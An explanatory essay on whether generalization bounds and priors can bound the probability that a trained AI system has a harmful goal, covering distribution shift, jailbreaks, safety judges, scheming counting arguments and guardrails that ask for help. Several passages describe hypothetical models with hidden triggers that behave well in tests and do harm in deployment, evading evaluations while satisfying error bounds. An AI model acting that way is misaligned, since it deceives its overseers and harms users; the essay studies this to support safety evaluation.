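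The correct label for each number never changes in this example. This assumption, known as *covariate shift*, often makes adaptation easier, but it doesn't help here. Redko and colleagues list several impossibility theorems, from 2010 and 2019, for learners that have labels from the old distribution but only unlabelled inputs from the new one. In some cases, adaptation fails no matter how much of both kinds of data the learner has.

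Developers have tried to shrink D by training a network to represent inputs from both distributions in the same way, but this can raise the best achievable joint error. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that this error was much higher with one such representation than with an ordinary pretrained network's. In the extreme case, the representation discards all information about the inputs, so the two distributions become identical but safe inputs can no longer be distinguished from harmful ones.

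A cleverer proof can't remove the need for labels either. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows that λ comes from using h* as an intermediate in the proof. Replacing h* with the true labelling rules eliminates λ but adds the error that one distribution's labelling rule makes on the other. Measuring that error still requires knowing the correct labels in deployment.

### The PAC-Bayes versions

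Germain and colleagues prove two bounds for models drawn at random from a posterior. Both start from an identity for tasks with two labels. If two models are drawn independently from the posterior, then

average error = ½ × P(the two disagree) + P(both are wrong).

The first bound follows the pattern of Ben-David and colleagues. It is the training error plus half the change in the disagreement rate plus the change in the rate at which both models are wrong. The last term again requires deployment labels, and in practice Germain and colleagues assume it is small and neglect it.

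This bound is trivial for a single fixed model, which is what Lamb and colleagues certify. Two draws always give the same model, so they never disagree, and both are wrong exactly when that model is wrong. The bound then limits the deployment error to the training error plus the difference between the two, which is true of any two numbers.

The second bound is more useful. In its simplest form, it is

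average deployment error ≤ ½ × P(disagreement in deployment) + c × P(both wrong in training) + P(new inputs).

If two models drawn from the posterior disagree on 4% of deployment inputs and are both wrong on 0.05% of training inputs, and if c is 10 and there are no new inputs, the limit is 4%/2 + 10 × 0.05% = 2.5%. Only the errors that models share are multiplied by c. A single model can't disagree with itself, so the first term is zero and the limit reduces to the density-ratio rule with its allowance for new inputs.

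The disagreement term suggests a practical warning sign. If half the models in the posterior behave harmfully under some hidden condition and half do not, they will start to disagree when that condition arises, and developers could notice this without labelling any data. The models will not disagree, however, if training gives them all the same hidden condition.

Simplicity affects these bounds only when an analyst estimates the error and disagreement rates from the samples used to choose the posterior. The ratio c and the share of new inputs depend only on the training and deployment distributions, so a stronger bias towards simple models cannot reduce them.

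### With deployment labels, simplicity drops out

Zhu and colleagues extend their bound on the accuracy of reasoning models to a new distribution, provided that a labelled sample from it is available. If the developer chose the model without looking at that sample, then with m′ new problems and n′ answers to each,

accuracy on the new distribution ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n′) √( ln(2/δ) / 2m′ ).

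This bound has the same form as the original, but without the description length C under the square root, which makes it an ordinary held-out bound.

This bound is also tighter. With 4,096 problems and 64 answers to each, its penalty is 2.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The original bound for mathematics had a penalty of 10.9 points, even though it used more than 450,000 problems.

Zhu and colleagues tested their four specialized models on one another's subjects. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's accuracy. Training on mathematics transferred best, with a gain of 25.9 points on general knowledge. Training on database queries did worst on mathematics, where the guarantee was 4 points below the original model's accuracy. All four models had been compressed to less than a kilobyte of changes, so their short descriptions did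 not determine which skills would transfer, and this had to be tested on each new subject.

As with any held-out bound, the bound does not depend on the length of the model's description, so a belief about inductive bias cannot change it. Zhu and colleagues say that their guarantees fail under distribution shift if labels are unavailable. A bias towards simplicity may well make a model behave better in new conditions, but a developer would have to measure that improvement or assume it.

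### How AI systems move away from the certified distribution

A bound can still hold when prompts are adversarial. Lamb and colleagues point out that the certified distribution can include jailbreaks, as it does for the Egida benchmark. The certificate then covers attacks drawn from the same source. But attackers can change their methods after the developer has fixed the model. If harmful failures have probability ε in training, and an attacker finds one and sends it repeatedly, all of that attacker's traffic fails. The ratio c is then at least 1/ε, so cε is at least 1 however small ε was. Angell and colleagues estimate that the worst rewording of one request to Phi-4 was about 190,000 times more likely to produce a harmful output than the original wording.

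Agents raise a different problem, because their actions affect what they see next. Zhu and colleagues handle this by treating a whole interaction as one example. Their database model could make queries for up to five turns before answering, and the bound covers the final result. This works if the environment always responds the same way to the same action, or if its randomness has a fixed distribution that does not depend on the model. Zhu and colleagues exclude live tools and environments that change between training and deployment.

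A bound on single steps is weaker. Suppose an agent errs on at most 0.07% of steps in situations where nothing has yet gone wrong. If each task takes 100 steps, up to 7% of tasks could include an error. After an error, the agent may face situations that the bound does not cover. The environment can also change without the agent causing it, as when a configuration error connected Claude models to the internet during security tests.

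Monitored models are updated routinely, and each update changes the distribution of inputs to the safety judge. In Lamb and colleagues' work, the certified distribution depends on the model's weights, decoding settings and system prompt, and on the prompts that people send. Their 16.9% certificate on BeaverTails covers answers from Alpaca-7B, so it does not guarantee how well a judge will perform on a current model's answers.

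Even a slight update can make the density-ratio rule useless. If the new version makes each token up to 1% more probable, a 1,000-token answer can become 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000, times as probable. The judge's error rate may hardly change, but the rule can't be used to show that. Lamb and colleagues say that recertifying an existing judge takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. Since the judge is already fixed, a held-out bound would be enough. With unlabelled data, the method of Bazinet and colleagues could bound how often an old judge and a new one disagree on the new traffic, but somebody would still need to know how often the old judge is wrong there.

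The hardest shift to handle is from testing to real use, if the model can tell them apart. Suppose a model contains a detector for real use and does harm whenever the detector fires. Every false alarm during testing counts as an error, so an error bound of 0.0007 means the detector fires in at most about one test in 1,400. The bound does not limit how often the detector fires in deployment.

A model's average accuracy at spotting tests is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Suppose a model does harm whenever it judges that it is in real use. If it judges correctly 90% of the time in both tests and real use, it would do harm in 10% of tests, and developers would notice. If it instead mistakes one test in 2,000 for real use and recognizes 10% of real uses, its average accuracy is only 55%, barely better than guessing, but it would satisfy the bound and then do harm in a tenth of its real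 uses. To do this, it needs only one cue that is fairly common in deployment and very rare in tests.

Hubinger and colleagues showed that a model's behaviour can depend on the year, and Clarke and colleagues showed that it can depend on a special prompt. Because the researchers constructed both cases, the experiments are evidence that a test can miss such behaviour, but not that ordinary training produces it.

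### Can developers keep testing during deployment?

One reply is that developers can keep certifying a model during deployment. They can label a random sample of real outputs every day and retrain the model when something goes wrong, to keep the certified distribution close to the current one. The debate safety case of Buhl and colleagues relies on online training of this kind.

Checking a random sample of deployment outputs is a good reply to much of the above. It supplies the deployment labels that the theorems require. It also removes the difference between tests and real use, because the sample comes from real use. If developers choose which outputs to check at random after the model has produced them, no cue in the input can reveal the choice.

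A bound still works well when conditions change slowly. If no event becomes more than 10% more probable from one day to the next, yesterday's bound of 0.0007 becomes 0.00077 today. Without fresh labels, the increase compounds daily, and the bound reaches about 0.012 after 30 days.

Sudden changes are harder to handle. Suppose people use a service a billion times a day and the developer labels 10,000 of each day's outputs. Each harmful output then has a one in 100,000 chance of being checked, so on average 100,000 harmful outputs occur by the time one enters the sample. This average is the same for common and rare failures, though a rare failure takes longer to reach it. If labelling takes an hour, the service will have handled about 42 million more requests before anyone knows about the problem.

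Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. It may be acceptable for rude answers or mistaken refusals, because the damage is limited and the developer can fix the model. If a single act could cause a catastrophe, fixing the model after the first occurrence is too late. Sampling never helps with harm that the labellers can't recognize.

Retraining creates a further complication because the old model helped to shape the conditions under which earlier data was sampled. Attackers will look for new weaknesses in the retrained model, and an agent will take different actions and so meet different situations.

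This is also the one place where simplicity could matter again, since a developer short of fresh labels may want to retrain and certify on the same day's sample. With 10,000 labelled examples and no errors, an 80-bit update has a bound of about 0.58%. If the developer instead retrains on one day's sample and certifies on the next day's before releasing the update, the bound is 0.03% for an update of any length, but the release is delayed by a day.

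## Can assumptions about training give the probability of a harmful goal?

Assumptions about training can give such a probability if they specify how often training produces each model. A generalization bound uses the prior only to set a price on each model. Suppose instead that training works like a lottery, drawing models at random according to the prior until one fits the data. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of a harmful goal against a safe one:

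P(harmful | data) / P(safe | data) = (P(data | harmful) / P(data | safe)) × (P(harmful) / P(safe)).

If the two models fit the data equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds equal the ratio of the prior weights. When a model of L bits has prior weight 2^(−L), the odds depend only on the difference between the models' lengths. This table assumes that one harmful goal and one safe goal are the only candidates.

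| Length of the harmful goal's description | Odds, harmful to safe | Share of runs with the harmful goal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits longer | 1 to 1,048,576 | about 0.0001% |
| 10 bits longer | 1 to 1,024 | about 0.1% |
| Equal | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 bits shorter | 8 to 1 | 89% |

The last column gives the probability that a single training run produces a harmful goal, which generalization bounds do not limit. Even if every harmful goal led to a catastrophe, a gap of ten bits would be just enough to meet the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example.

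So an assumption about inductive bias does give a risk figure here, but the figure is only as reliable as the assumption. An error of 13 bits, which would barely change a generalization bound, could lead an analyst to report odds of 1 to 1,024 when the true odds are 8 to 1.

### Ten bits longer in which language?

Switching to another programming language can lengthen one goal's description and shorten the other's. If each translator takes 1,000 bits, the gap between the goals can change by up to 2,000 bits, enough to multiply or divide the odds by about 10^600. As the "saferous" example showed, either goal can be the shorter one. Restricting the choice to universal priors such as Solomonoff's doesn't help much. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out that these priors can distribute their weight arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length.

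If training works like a random draw of weights, however, the analyst doesn't have to choose a description language, because the architecture and the distribution of starting weights determine how probable each function is. Suppose a network has a million weights, each +1 or −1, and all settings are equally likely. If a safe solution needs particular values for 1,000 of the weights and works whatever the others are, 2^999,000 settings produce it. If a harmful solution needs particular values for 1,010 weights, 2^998,990 settings produce it. A random draw is then 1,024 times as likely to give the safe solution. The length of each goal's description in English or Python is relevant only if it tracks these counts, and nobody knows how to count the settings that give a large language model a particular goal.

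Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that this kind of counting favours simple functions in general. They consider a learner that picks a network uniformly from all those that fit the data, which they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule. Suppose the large network has width W and depth D, but a smaller one of width w and depth d could already explain the data. The small network can sit inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, so the uniform choice usually generalizes well. Its error rate is at most about

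w × d × W × D / n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about ten million weights. Nobody could run this learner in practice, and the theorem does not cover gradient descent.

### Which functions do random weights produce?

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, directly measured the preference for simple functions in a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. When they set the weights at random, some functions came up repeatedly. If all 2^128 possible functions were equally likely, even ten billion random settings would almost certainly produce no repeats. The common functions were all simple by a standard measure based on compression. The researchers estimate from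 this pattern that the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

They explain this with a general result about maps from inputs to outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b),

where K is the approximate complexity of the function f, and a and b depend on the map. One bit of complexity therefore need not be worth one factor of two. If a were 0.5, ten extra bits would lower the ceiling by a factor of 32 instead of 1,024. The result also gives only a ceiling, so a simple function can still be rare.

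Valle Pérez and colleagues then used the preference in a PAC-Bayes bound. Let P(U) be the probability that randomly drawn weights label all m training examples correctly. If training samples from the networks that do so in proportion to their prior weight, their average error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

They estimated P(U) with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that matches a randomly initialized network exactly in the limit of infinite width. For convolutional networks trained on 10,000 images sorted into two classes, the bounds on error were 13.4% on MNIST, where the actual error was 2.3%, and 48.5% on CIFAR-10, where the actual error was 32.0%.

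Here ε is an average over training runs, so if the average error is at most 13.4%, at most about 27% of runs can produce a network with an error rate above 50%. But the bound applies to ordinary training only if gradient descent samples the fitting networks nearly uniformly. The researchers list this as the assumption most in need of further testing. Even if it holds, the bound does not limit the probability of a harmful goal that causes no errors on the training distribution, because such a goal adds nothing to the average error.

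### Does gradient descent sample in the same way?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the assumption by training between 10,000 and a million networks in each setting. In the main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They stopped each run when the network got every training image right, then recorded its labels for 100 test images. They treated each list of 100 labels as a different function, which allows about 10^30 possibilities. They drew a million samples from the corresponding Gaussian process to estimate how often random sampling would produce each function.

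The two methods mostly found the same functions. A few dozen of them accounted for 90% of the runs, and their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for Bayesian sampling. The correlation also appeared with other optimizers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and with a network that classified film reviews. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of inductive bias, with smaller effects from the optimizer and settings such as batch size.

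This is good evidence about why networks generalize, but it is not precise enough for a safety case. In the main experiment, functions that never appeared among the million Bayesian samples accounted for 2.3% of training runs, which is 23 times the 0.1% allowance. The comparison also can't cover functions too rare to appear in a million runs, and the researchers only conjecture that the agreement extends to them.

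The experiment also counts two networks as the same function if they give the same labels to the 100 test images, even if they behave differently on every other input. A safe network and one with a hidden trigger would usually count as the same function, so the close match between the two methods provides no evidence about how likely training is to produce one rather than the other.

Later experiments found larger differences between training and random sampling when data are scarce. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tries to reconcile seemingly conflicting earlier results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fit a training set of up to 32 examples, and found that these networks generalized worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used far more data and found that typical networks that fit the data often did as well as trained ones,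 or better.

Drawing random weights until some fit hundreds of images would take far too long, so Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It flips the signs of a few random weights at a time and becomes less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often. It estimates how many weight settings produce each combination from the corrections needed to visit them all equally often. The networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1, and a single estimate could take more than three weeks of computing. These are the test accuracies for the basic network on MNIST.

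| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Across three architectures and two datasets, the gap was 21 to 30 points with 30 images and 5 to 14 points with 600. It did not shrink at every step; for the deeper network on MNIST, it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. The overall trend fits the small differences that Mingard and colleagues found at 10,000 images, though the two studies used different kinds of network.

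Even at 600 images, the lottery describes training poorly. In the example above, the randomly sampled networks made about twice as many mistakes as the trained one. The number of networks that fit the training data also falls off steeply on either side of the most common accuracy, so random sampling would hardly ever produce a network as accurate as the trained one. The trained network's higher accuracy is reassuring about ordinary errors. But it also shows that training can strongly favour networks that are rare under the prior, and nothing guarantees that the networks it favours will always be safe.

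### Measuring the prior weight of a trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think it is "likely false" that training real networks is exact Bayesian sampling. When the loss forms a valley, gradient descent moves weights to the bottom much faster in steep directions than in shallow ones, so the weights end up distributed differently from a Bayesian posterior. They find it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a given valley is proportional to the valley's size.

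They also developed a way to estimate the prior probability of a trained network. They measure how far the weights can move in many random directions before the network's behaviour changes noticeably, then convert those distances into a volume. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000 that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like the trained model.

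To compare a harmful model with a safe one, an analyst would have to subtract one such exponent from another. The exponent for Pythia 31M corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. An error of one part in 100 million would be 12 bits, enough to change the odds by a factor of about 4,000. The estimates are far less accurate than that. The basic version of the method gives estimates that are too low by millions of orders of magnitude, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know how accurate their improved version is.

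The method may still help rank models when the differences are large. The researchers trained one image classifier normally and another to fit its training images while doing badly on others. The second had a smaller volume, and so less prior weight, and they could detect the difference using only training images on which the two classifiers behaved alike. A generalization bound could separate the two only if their errors or file lengths differed. However, the second classifier failed on ordinary images, whereas a harmful goal that depends on a rare condition might change the volume very little. Scherlis and Belrose hope such methods will eventually help detect hidden behaviour, including scheming. They also suggest estimating what share of starting weights leads training to a given behaviour, which would be close to the per-run probability.

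### Do more possible schemers make scheming more likely?

Many arguments about scheming depend on an unstated prior. In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith set out a *counting argument* that there are many more possible schemers than non-schemers. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because any such goal may give it a reason to perform well in training and pursue the goal later.

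Carlsmith does not treat that count as a probability, because training may favor some models over others. He gives more weight to a looser argument that there seem to be many ways for training to end in scheming, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks can't generalize. They cite an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. The training data contained 992 of the 100 million possible problems, and there are 19,999 possible sums. Of all the functions that fit those 992 problems, only one in 19,999 gives the right answer to any particular new problem. If training were equally likely to produce any of these functions, the network would get about 0.005% of new problems right. Real networks do learn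 to add, so counting the functions that fit the training data is a bad guide to what training produces.

They also reject the idea that an AI system has a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill with almost anything. In their view, a goal is just a description of a pattern in behaviour, and training shapes that behaviour. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

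Evan Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He argued that a prior should count the programs or weight settings that implement each function, and that simple functions have far more of them. Suppose every program has 1,000 bits of memory. A rule that needs 50 bits leaves 950 unused, so 2^950 programs implement it. If memorizing the data takes 500 bits, only 2^500 programs implement each way of memorizing it. It would take 2^450 different ways of memorizing the data to match the number of programs that implement the simple rule. Under this count, programs that follow simple rules can outnumber programs that memorize, so a counting argument for scheming does not automatically share the flaw in the counting argument about addition.

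Belrose answered that neural networks do not search over programs of different lengths, because gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network of fixed size and structure. Hubinger thought the same reasoning could be adapted to algorithms of fixed size, but agreed that there was no airtight argument that scheming is likely. He expected more from experiments than from theory.

The disagreement is easier to see if the prior weights of all the harmful goals are added up. If harmful goal i has a description gᵢ bits longer than that of the only safe goal, then

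odds of harm = the sum of 2^(−gᵢ) over all harmful goals that fit the data.

About a million harmful goals, each 30 bits longer than the safe one, would together have odds of about 1 to 1,000. If each were only 15 bits longer, the odds would be about 32 to 1 in favour of a harmful goal. The number of possible schemers therefore matters, but only in combination with the weight of each one. Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1% implies that the sum is at most about 0.001. Carlsmith's looser argument implies that we have no good reason to think it is so small. Neither side has measured any of the terms in the sum.

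The addition example refutes the idea that training gives equal weight to every function that fits the training data, but it is much weaker evidence against scheming. A network that has memorized its data gets ordinary new problems wrong, whereas a successful schemer gets them right until it has a reason to behave differently.

### No Free Lunch

Belrose and Pope's calculation about addition is an instance of the No Free Lunch theorems, which state that no learner can do better than chance on average over all possible functions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives a simple version. If a function has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and someone has observed its output for m inputs, k^(n−m) functions still fit. For any unobserved input, exactly 1/k of these functions give each possible output. Someone who starts with equal weights on all functions therefore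 learns nothing about the outputs for the remaining inputs.

The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical example of evolution. Each creature computes some function on the numbers 0 to 18, and survives a day only if it returns that day's number unchanged. The number is different each day. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive the first three days will survive the fourth. Selection has removed the creatures that failed without making the survivors any better at new tests.

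Experience with earlier learning problems does not remove the difficulty, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, and the same counting applies to it. Someone who argues that a new model will have a safe goal because earlier models did must assume that the new training run resembles the earlier ones in the relevant way. This assumption may be reasonable, but justifying it from the record of earlier models also requires some prior.

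The paper's answer is its preference for accessible predictors, which a short program could produce from information already available. Even the text of *Hamlet* is accessible in this sense, because a computer connected to the internet can download it with a short command. The ideal predictor in this scheme is a form of Solomonoff's, with access to all the existing information. The main theorem compares it with any rival:

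loss of the ideal predictor − loss of the rival ≤ extra information the rival has about the data + a constant.

A rival can thus do much better only if its code contains information about the data that was not already available. This is a good reason to choose such a prior if one is needed, but it doesn't yield a usable probability of a harmful goal. No algorithm can compute the ideal predictor, and an unknown constant of even ten bits would be as large as the whole gap in the 1-to-1,024 example. The guarantee is also relative, so the ideal predictor may be inaccurate if every available rival is too. If its loss exceeded a rival's by ten bits, it could have given a probability of 1 in 1,024 to an event to which the rival correctly gave a probability of 1. The paper also leaves open whether practical training methods favour all short programs, which someone would need to know to apply this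 prior to a trained model.

### Treating training runs as the sample

Developers could avoid choosing a prior by training many models and checking each for a harmful goal. The rule of three then applies to runs instead of inputs. If k independent runs produce no harmful goal, the per-run probability is at most about 3/k with 95% confidence. For small k, the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/k), is somewhat lower:

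| Runs inspected, with no harmful goal | Upper limit on the per-run probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Estimating the probability by repeating training works well for small networks. If a function never appears in a million of Mingard and colleagues' runs, its probability is at most about three in a million. But developers train only a few frontier models, and they usually change the data or methods between them, so the runs are not repeated samples from the same training process. Repeating only fine-tuning, the last stage, takes less compute but doesn't solve this problem. Ten fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model still provide only one observation of pretraining, and all ten may inherit the same hidden flaw.

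If inspectors detect a harmful goal with probability d, the limit rises to about 3/(dk), so a detection rate of 50% doubles the number of runs needed for the same limit. The auditors in the study by Treutlein and colleagues caught all three sabotaging models, but with only three models, the detection rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence.

Developers could train thousands of small models instead, but they would have to assume that a large model acquires harmful goals no more often than the small ones. Experiments at several sizes could support that assumption by showing a steady trend, though the trend might change at untested sizes.

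A few full-scale runs can still rule out the most alarming priors. If the odds were 8 to 1 in favor of a harmful goal, the chance that five independent, reliably inspected runs would all come out clean would be about 1 in 59,000. But five clean runs would be more than 99% likely whether the harmful goal was 10 or 20 bits longer than the safe one, so they would not help us distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

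## Which theorems do bound the probability of harm, and what do they assume?

Several theorems bound the probability of harm itself, and some still hold when conditions change. They apply to a system that considers many hypotheses and refrains from acting when a plausible one disagrees or predicts harm. They don't require an estimate of how often training produces a harmful model, but they need an assumption that PAC-Bayes bounds don't, usually that the correct hypothesis is among those the system considers.

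### Acting only where plausible models agree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda study a program that learns to imitate a person, the *demonstrator*, while doing the demonstrator's job. The program has no separate training phase, and nothing resets after a mistake. At any step, it can ask the demonstrator to choose the action instead.

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it does the following:

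1. It ranks the models by current weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number fixed in advance.
2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator.

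Suppose the imitator is driving a car and has kept two models. One assigns 90% probability to braking and 10% to steering. The other assigns 60% to braking, 10% to steering and 30% to accelerating. The imitator brakes 60% of the time, steers 10% of the time, never accelerates on its own, and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time.

As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action than the demonstrator is. Asking can raise the action's total probability slightly, because the demonstrator may choose it when asked. If θ is the probability of asking, the total is at most 1 + θ times the action's probability under the demonstrator. If the first model is the true one, the car steers 13% of the time instead of 10%, but it still never accelerates, because the demonstrator never would.

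The imitator can therefore handle a harmful model that agrees with the true, safe model until 2032. Suppose the harmful model starts with 1,000 times the weight of the true one. While the two agree, Bayes' rule leaves that ratio unchanged, so the imitator keeps both if α is small enough. In 2032 their disagreement triggers a query. If training instead drew a single model according to these weights, it would almost certainly draw the harmful one.

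### What a low prior weight costs

Let w be the prior weight of the true demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of the imitator ever dropping the true model is at most α/w. Bad luck can lower the true model's weight, but the chance that it ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. With δ = α/w, the weight otherwise stays at or above α, which is enough for the imitator to keep the model. For an event that the demonstrator would never cause, it follows that

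P(the imitator ever causes the event) ≤ α/w.

If α is a thousandth of w, the bound is 0.1%, which Clymer and colleagues gave as an example threshold. The bound also covers an unlimited period of use, whereas a bound on the error rate per use has to be multiplied by the number of uses.

A small α means more questions, however. With A possible actions, the theorem about questions is

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

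Because the sum is finite, questions become rarer over time, though they may never stop. But if α is a thousandth of w, the limit grows roughly as 1/w⁴. One more bit in the demonstrator's description halves w and so multiplies the limit by 16, while the same bit would add only 0.69/n to a PAC-Bayes bound for an error-free model. With two actions and a w of one in a thousand, the limit is about 5 × 10²², which an imitator taking a billion steps a second would need more than 1.5 million years to reach, even if it asked at every step.

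The theorem for events that the demonstrator causes only rarely is weaker still. If such an event has probability p under the demonstrator over t steps, and s is the right-hand side of the previous formula, then

The probability that the imitator causes the event and never drops the true model is at most t²s / (ln Y − 3 ln ln(1 + Y^(1/3)))³, where Y = t²s / 27p.

In the same example, after 1,000 steps, this limit is less than 1 only if p is below about one in 10^1,600,000,000. The result is therefore useful only as protection against things the demonstrator would never do.

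In a small simulation, the imitator asked for help far less often than the theorem allows. It recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, with about half a million possible models of the demonstrator and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. A client would quit once the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. With equal prior weights, the theorem's limit would have been about 2 × 10⁵⁰ questions. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better proof could close this gap.

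The simulation included the true demonstrator in the list by design. Without that assumption, all the kept models could agree on an action that the demonstrator would never take, and the imitator would take it without asking. Cohen and colleagues concede that no computational model will match a real demonstrator exactly. They also concede that they can offer no general guidance on estimating w, which developers need to set α. Finally, they assume that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

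Observing the demonstrator for a while first can raise the true model's weight, which tightens the bounds. This helps little if each rival model starts to differ from the true model on a different later day, because each day's data then rules out only a few rivals. A set of models with hidden triggers could behave this way.

### Does the result carry over to neural networks?

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing the paper, claims that the construction limits what *mesa-optimizers* could accomplish. These are learned models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the developers' goal. Commenters mainly debated whether anything like this list of models exists when developers train a neural network.

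One critic pointed out that gradient descent searches locally and ends up with a single model, roughly the easiest one to find. If that model is deceptive, the existence of a safe one elsewhere does not help. A defender replied that developers could approximate the list by training several networks from different random starting points. The critic expected networks trained the same way to behave very similarly, and more so as they get larger, so they might all agree on a harmful action.

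Suppose each independent training run has a 10% chance of producing a safe model. Then 66 runs have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one, and one safe model is enough to veto a harmful action. This is a much weaker requirement than having 99.9% of runs turn out safe. But runs that start from the same pretrained model are not independent. The safe model would also have to give every harmful action a probability close to zero, and 66 models might disagree about so many harmless actions that the system would constantly request help.

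The defender also suggested training a predictor on artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity prior and rewarding it for abstaining when unsure. If the real world resembles a draw from the same prior, the predictor cannot distinguish training from deployment. The critic doubted that a system could be competitive without real data, which would reveal the date and much else. They eventually agreed that the main difficulty was the assumption that the prior covers the real world.

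In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue more broadly that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They answer six opposing arguments, most of which involve a subroutine inside the learner. They judge what is likely but don't supply the missing theorem for neural networks.

### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

If one untried action leads to permanent success and another to permanent ruin, and nothing distinguishes them, no learner can reliably choose the right one. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) solve this problem by giving the learner a mentor to ask and a measure of how similar two situations are. They assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too complex, but they need no prior over models of the mentor.

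An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent takes it only if the mentor has already taken the same action in a situation within a distance ε of the present one, and otherwise asks. The crucial assumption is *local generalization*. If the agent copies what the mentor would do in situation s′ while actually in situation s, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe changes by at most

L × the distance between s and s′,

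where L is a constant. Each mistaken action that the agent takes without asking therefore adds at most Lε to the risk. This applies whatever the reason for the proposal, so a hidden trigger would achieve little unless the mentor had already taken the harmful action in a similar situation.

With a suitable ε, the total extra risk over T steps, compared with the mentor's, is at most a constant times

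L × T^(−1/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ).

Here n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, d is the complexity of the class of policies, and σ is smaller if the environment can concentrate on particular situations. The total risk falls towards zero as T grows, a much stronger result than a falling risk per step. The share of steps on which the agent asks also falls towards zero. Plaut and colleagues also prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's.

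The improvement is extremely slow when situations have many dimensions. After a million steps, the factor T^(−1/(2n+2)) is 0.03 with one dimension, 0.53 with ten and 0.93 with a hundred. Halving it takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 6 × 10⁶⁰ times as many with a hundred. The bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks at the same rate.

The agent also needs a perfect measure of distance. In Plaut and colleagues' example, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same risk as a 3 mm one, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the measure has to place the two far apart. Without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even if the class of possible mentors is simple. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

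### A limit on harm from each action

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a guardrail that checks proposed actions one at a time, using plausible hypotheses about how the world works. Each hypothesis gives a probability that an action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimated risk is above a threshold. The guarantee concerns the consequences of actions, so it does not depend on what goal the agent has learned.

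They compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Taking an average could let the majority outvote the one who correctly predicts a disaster. Suppose three theories remain after the data so far:

| Theory | Current weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.1% | 0.090% |
| Second | 9.9% | 1% | 0.099% |
| Third | 0.1% | 80% | 0.080% |

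The average risk is 0.27%, but if the third theory is true, the real risk is 80%.

One of their theorems assumes independent data from a fixed distribution. Under it, the theory with the highest product of weight and harm gives a valid upper limit on the probability of harm once there is enough data. In the example, that is the second theory, with 1%. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so a developer cannot tell whether the limit is valid yet. In the example, the limit is not yet valid if the third theory is true.

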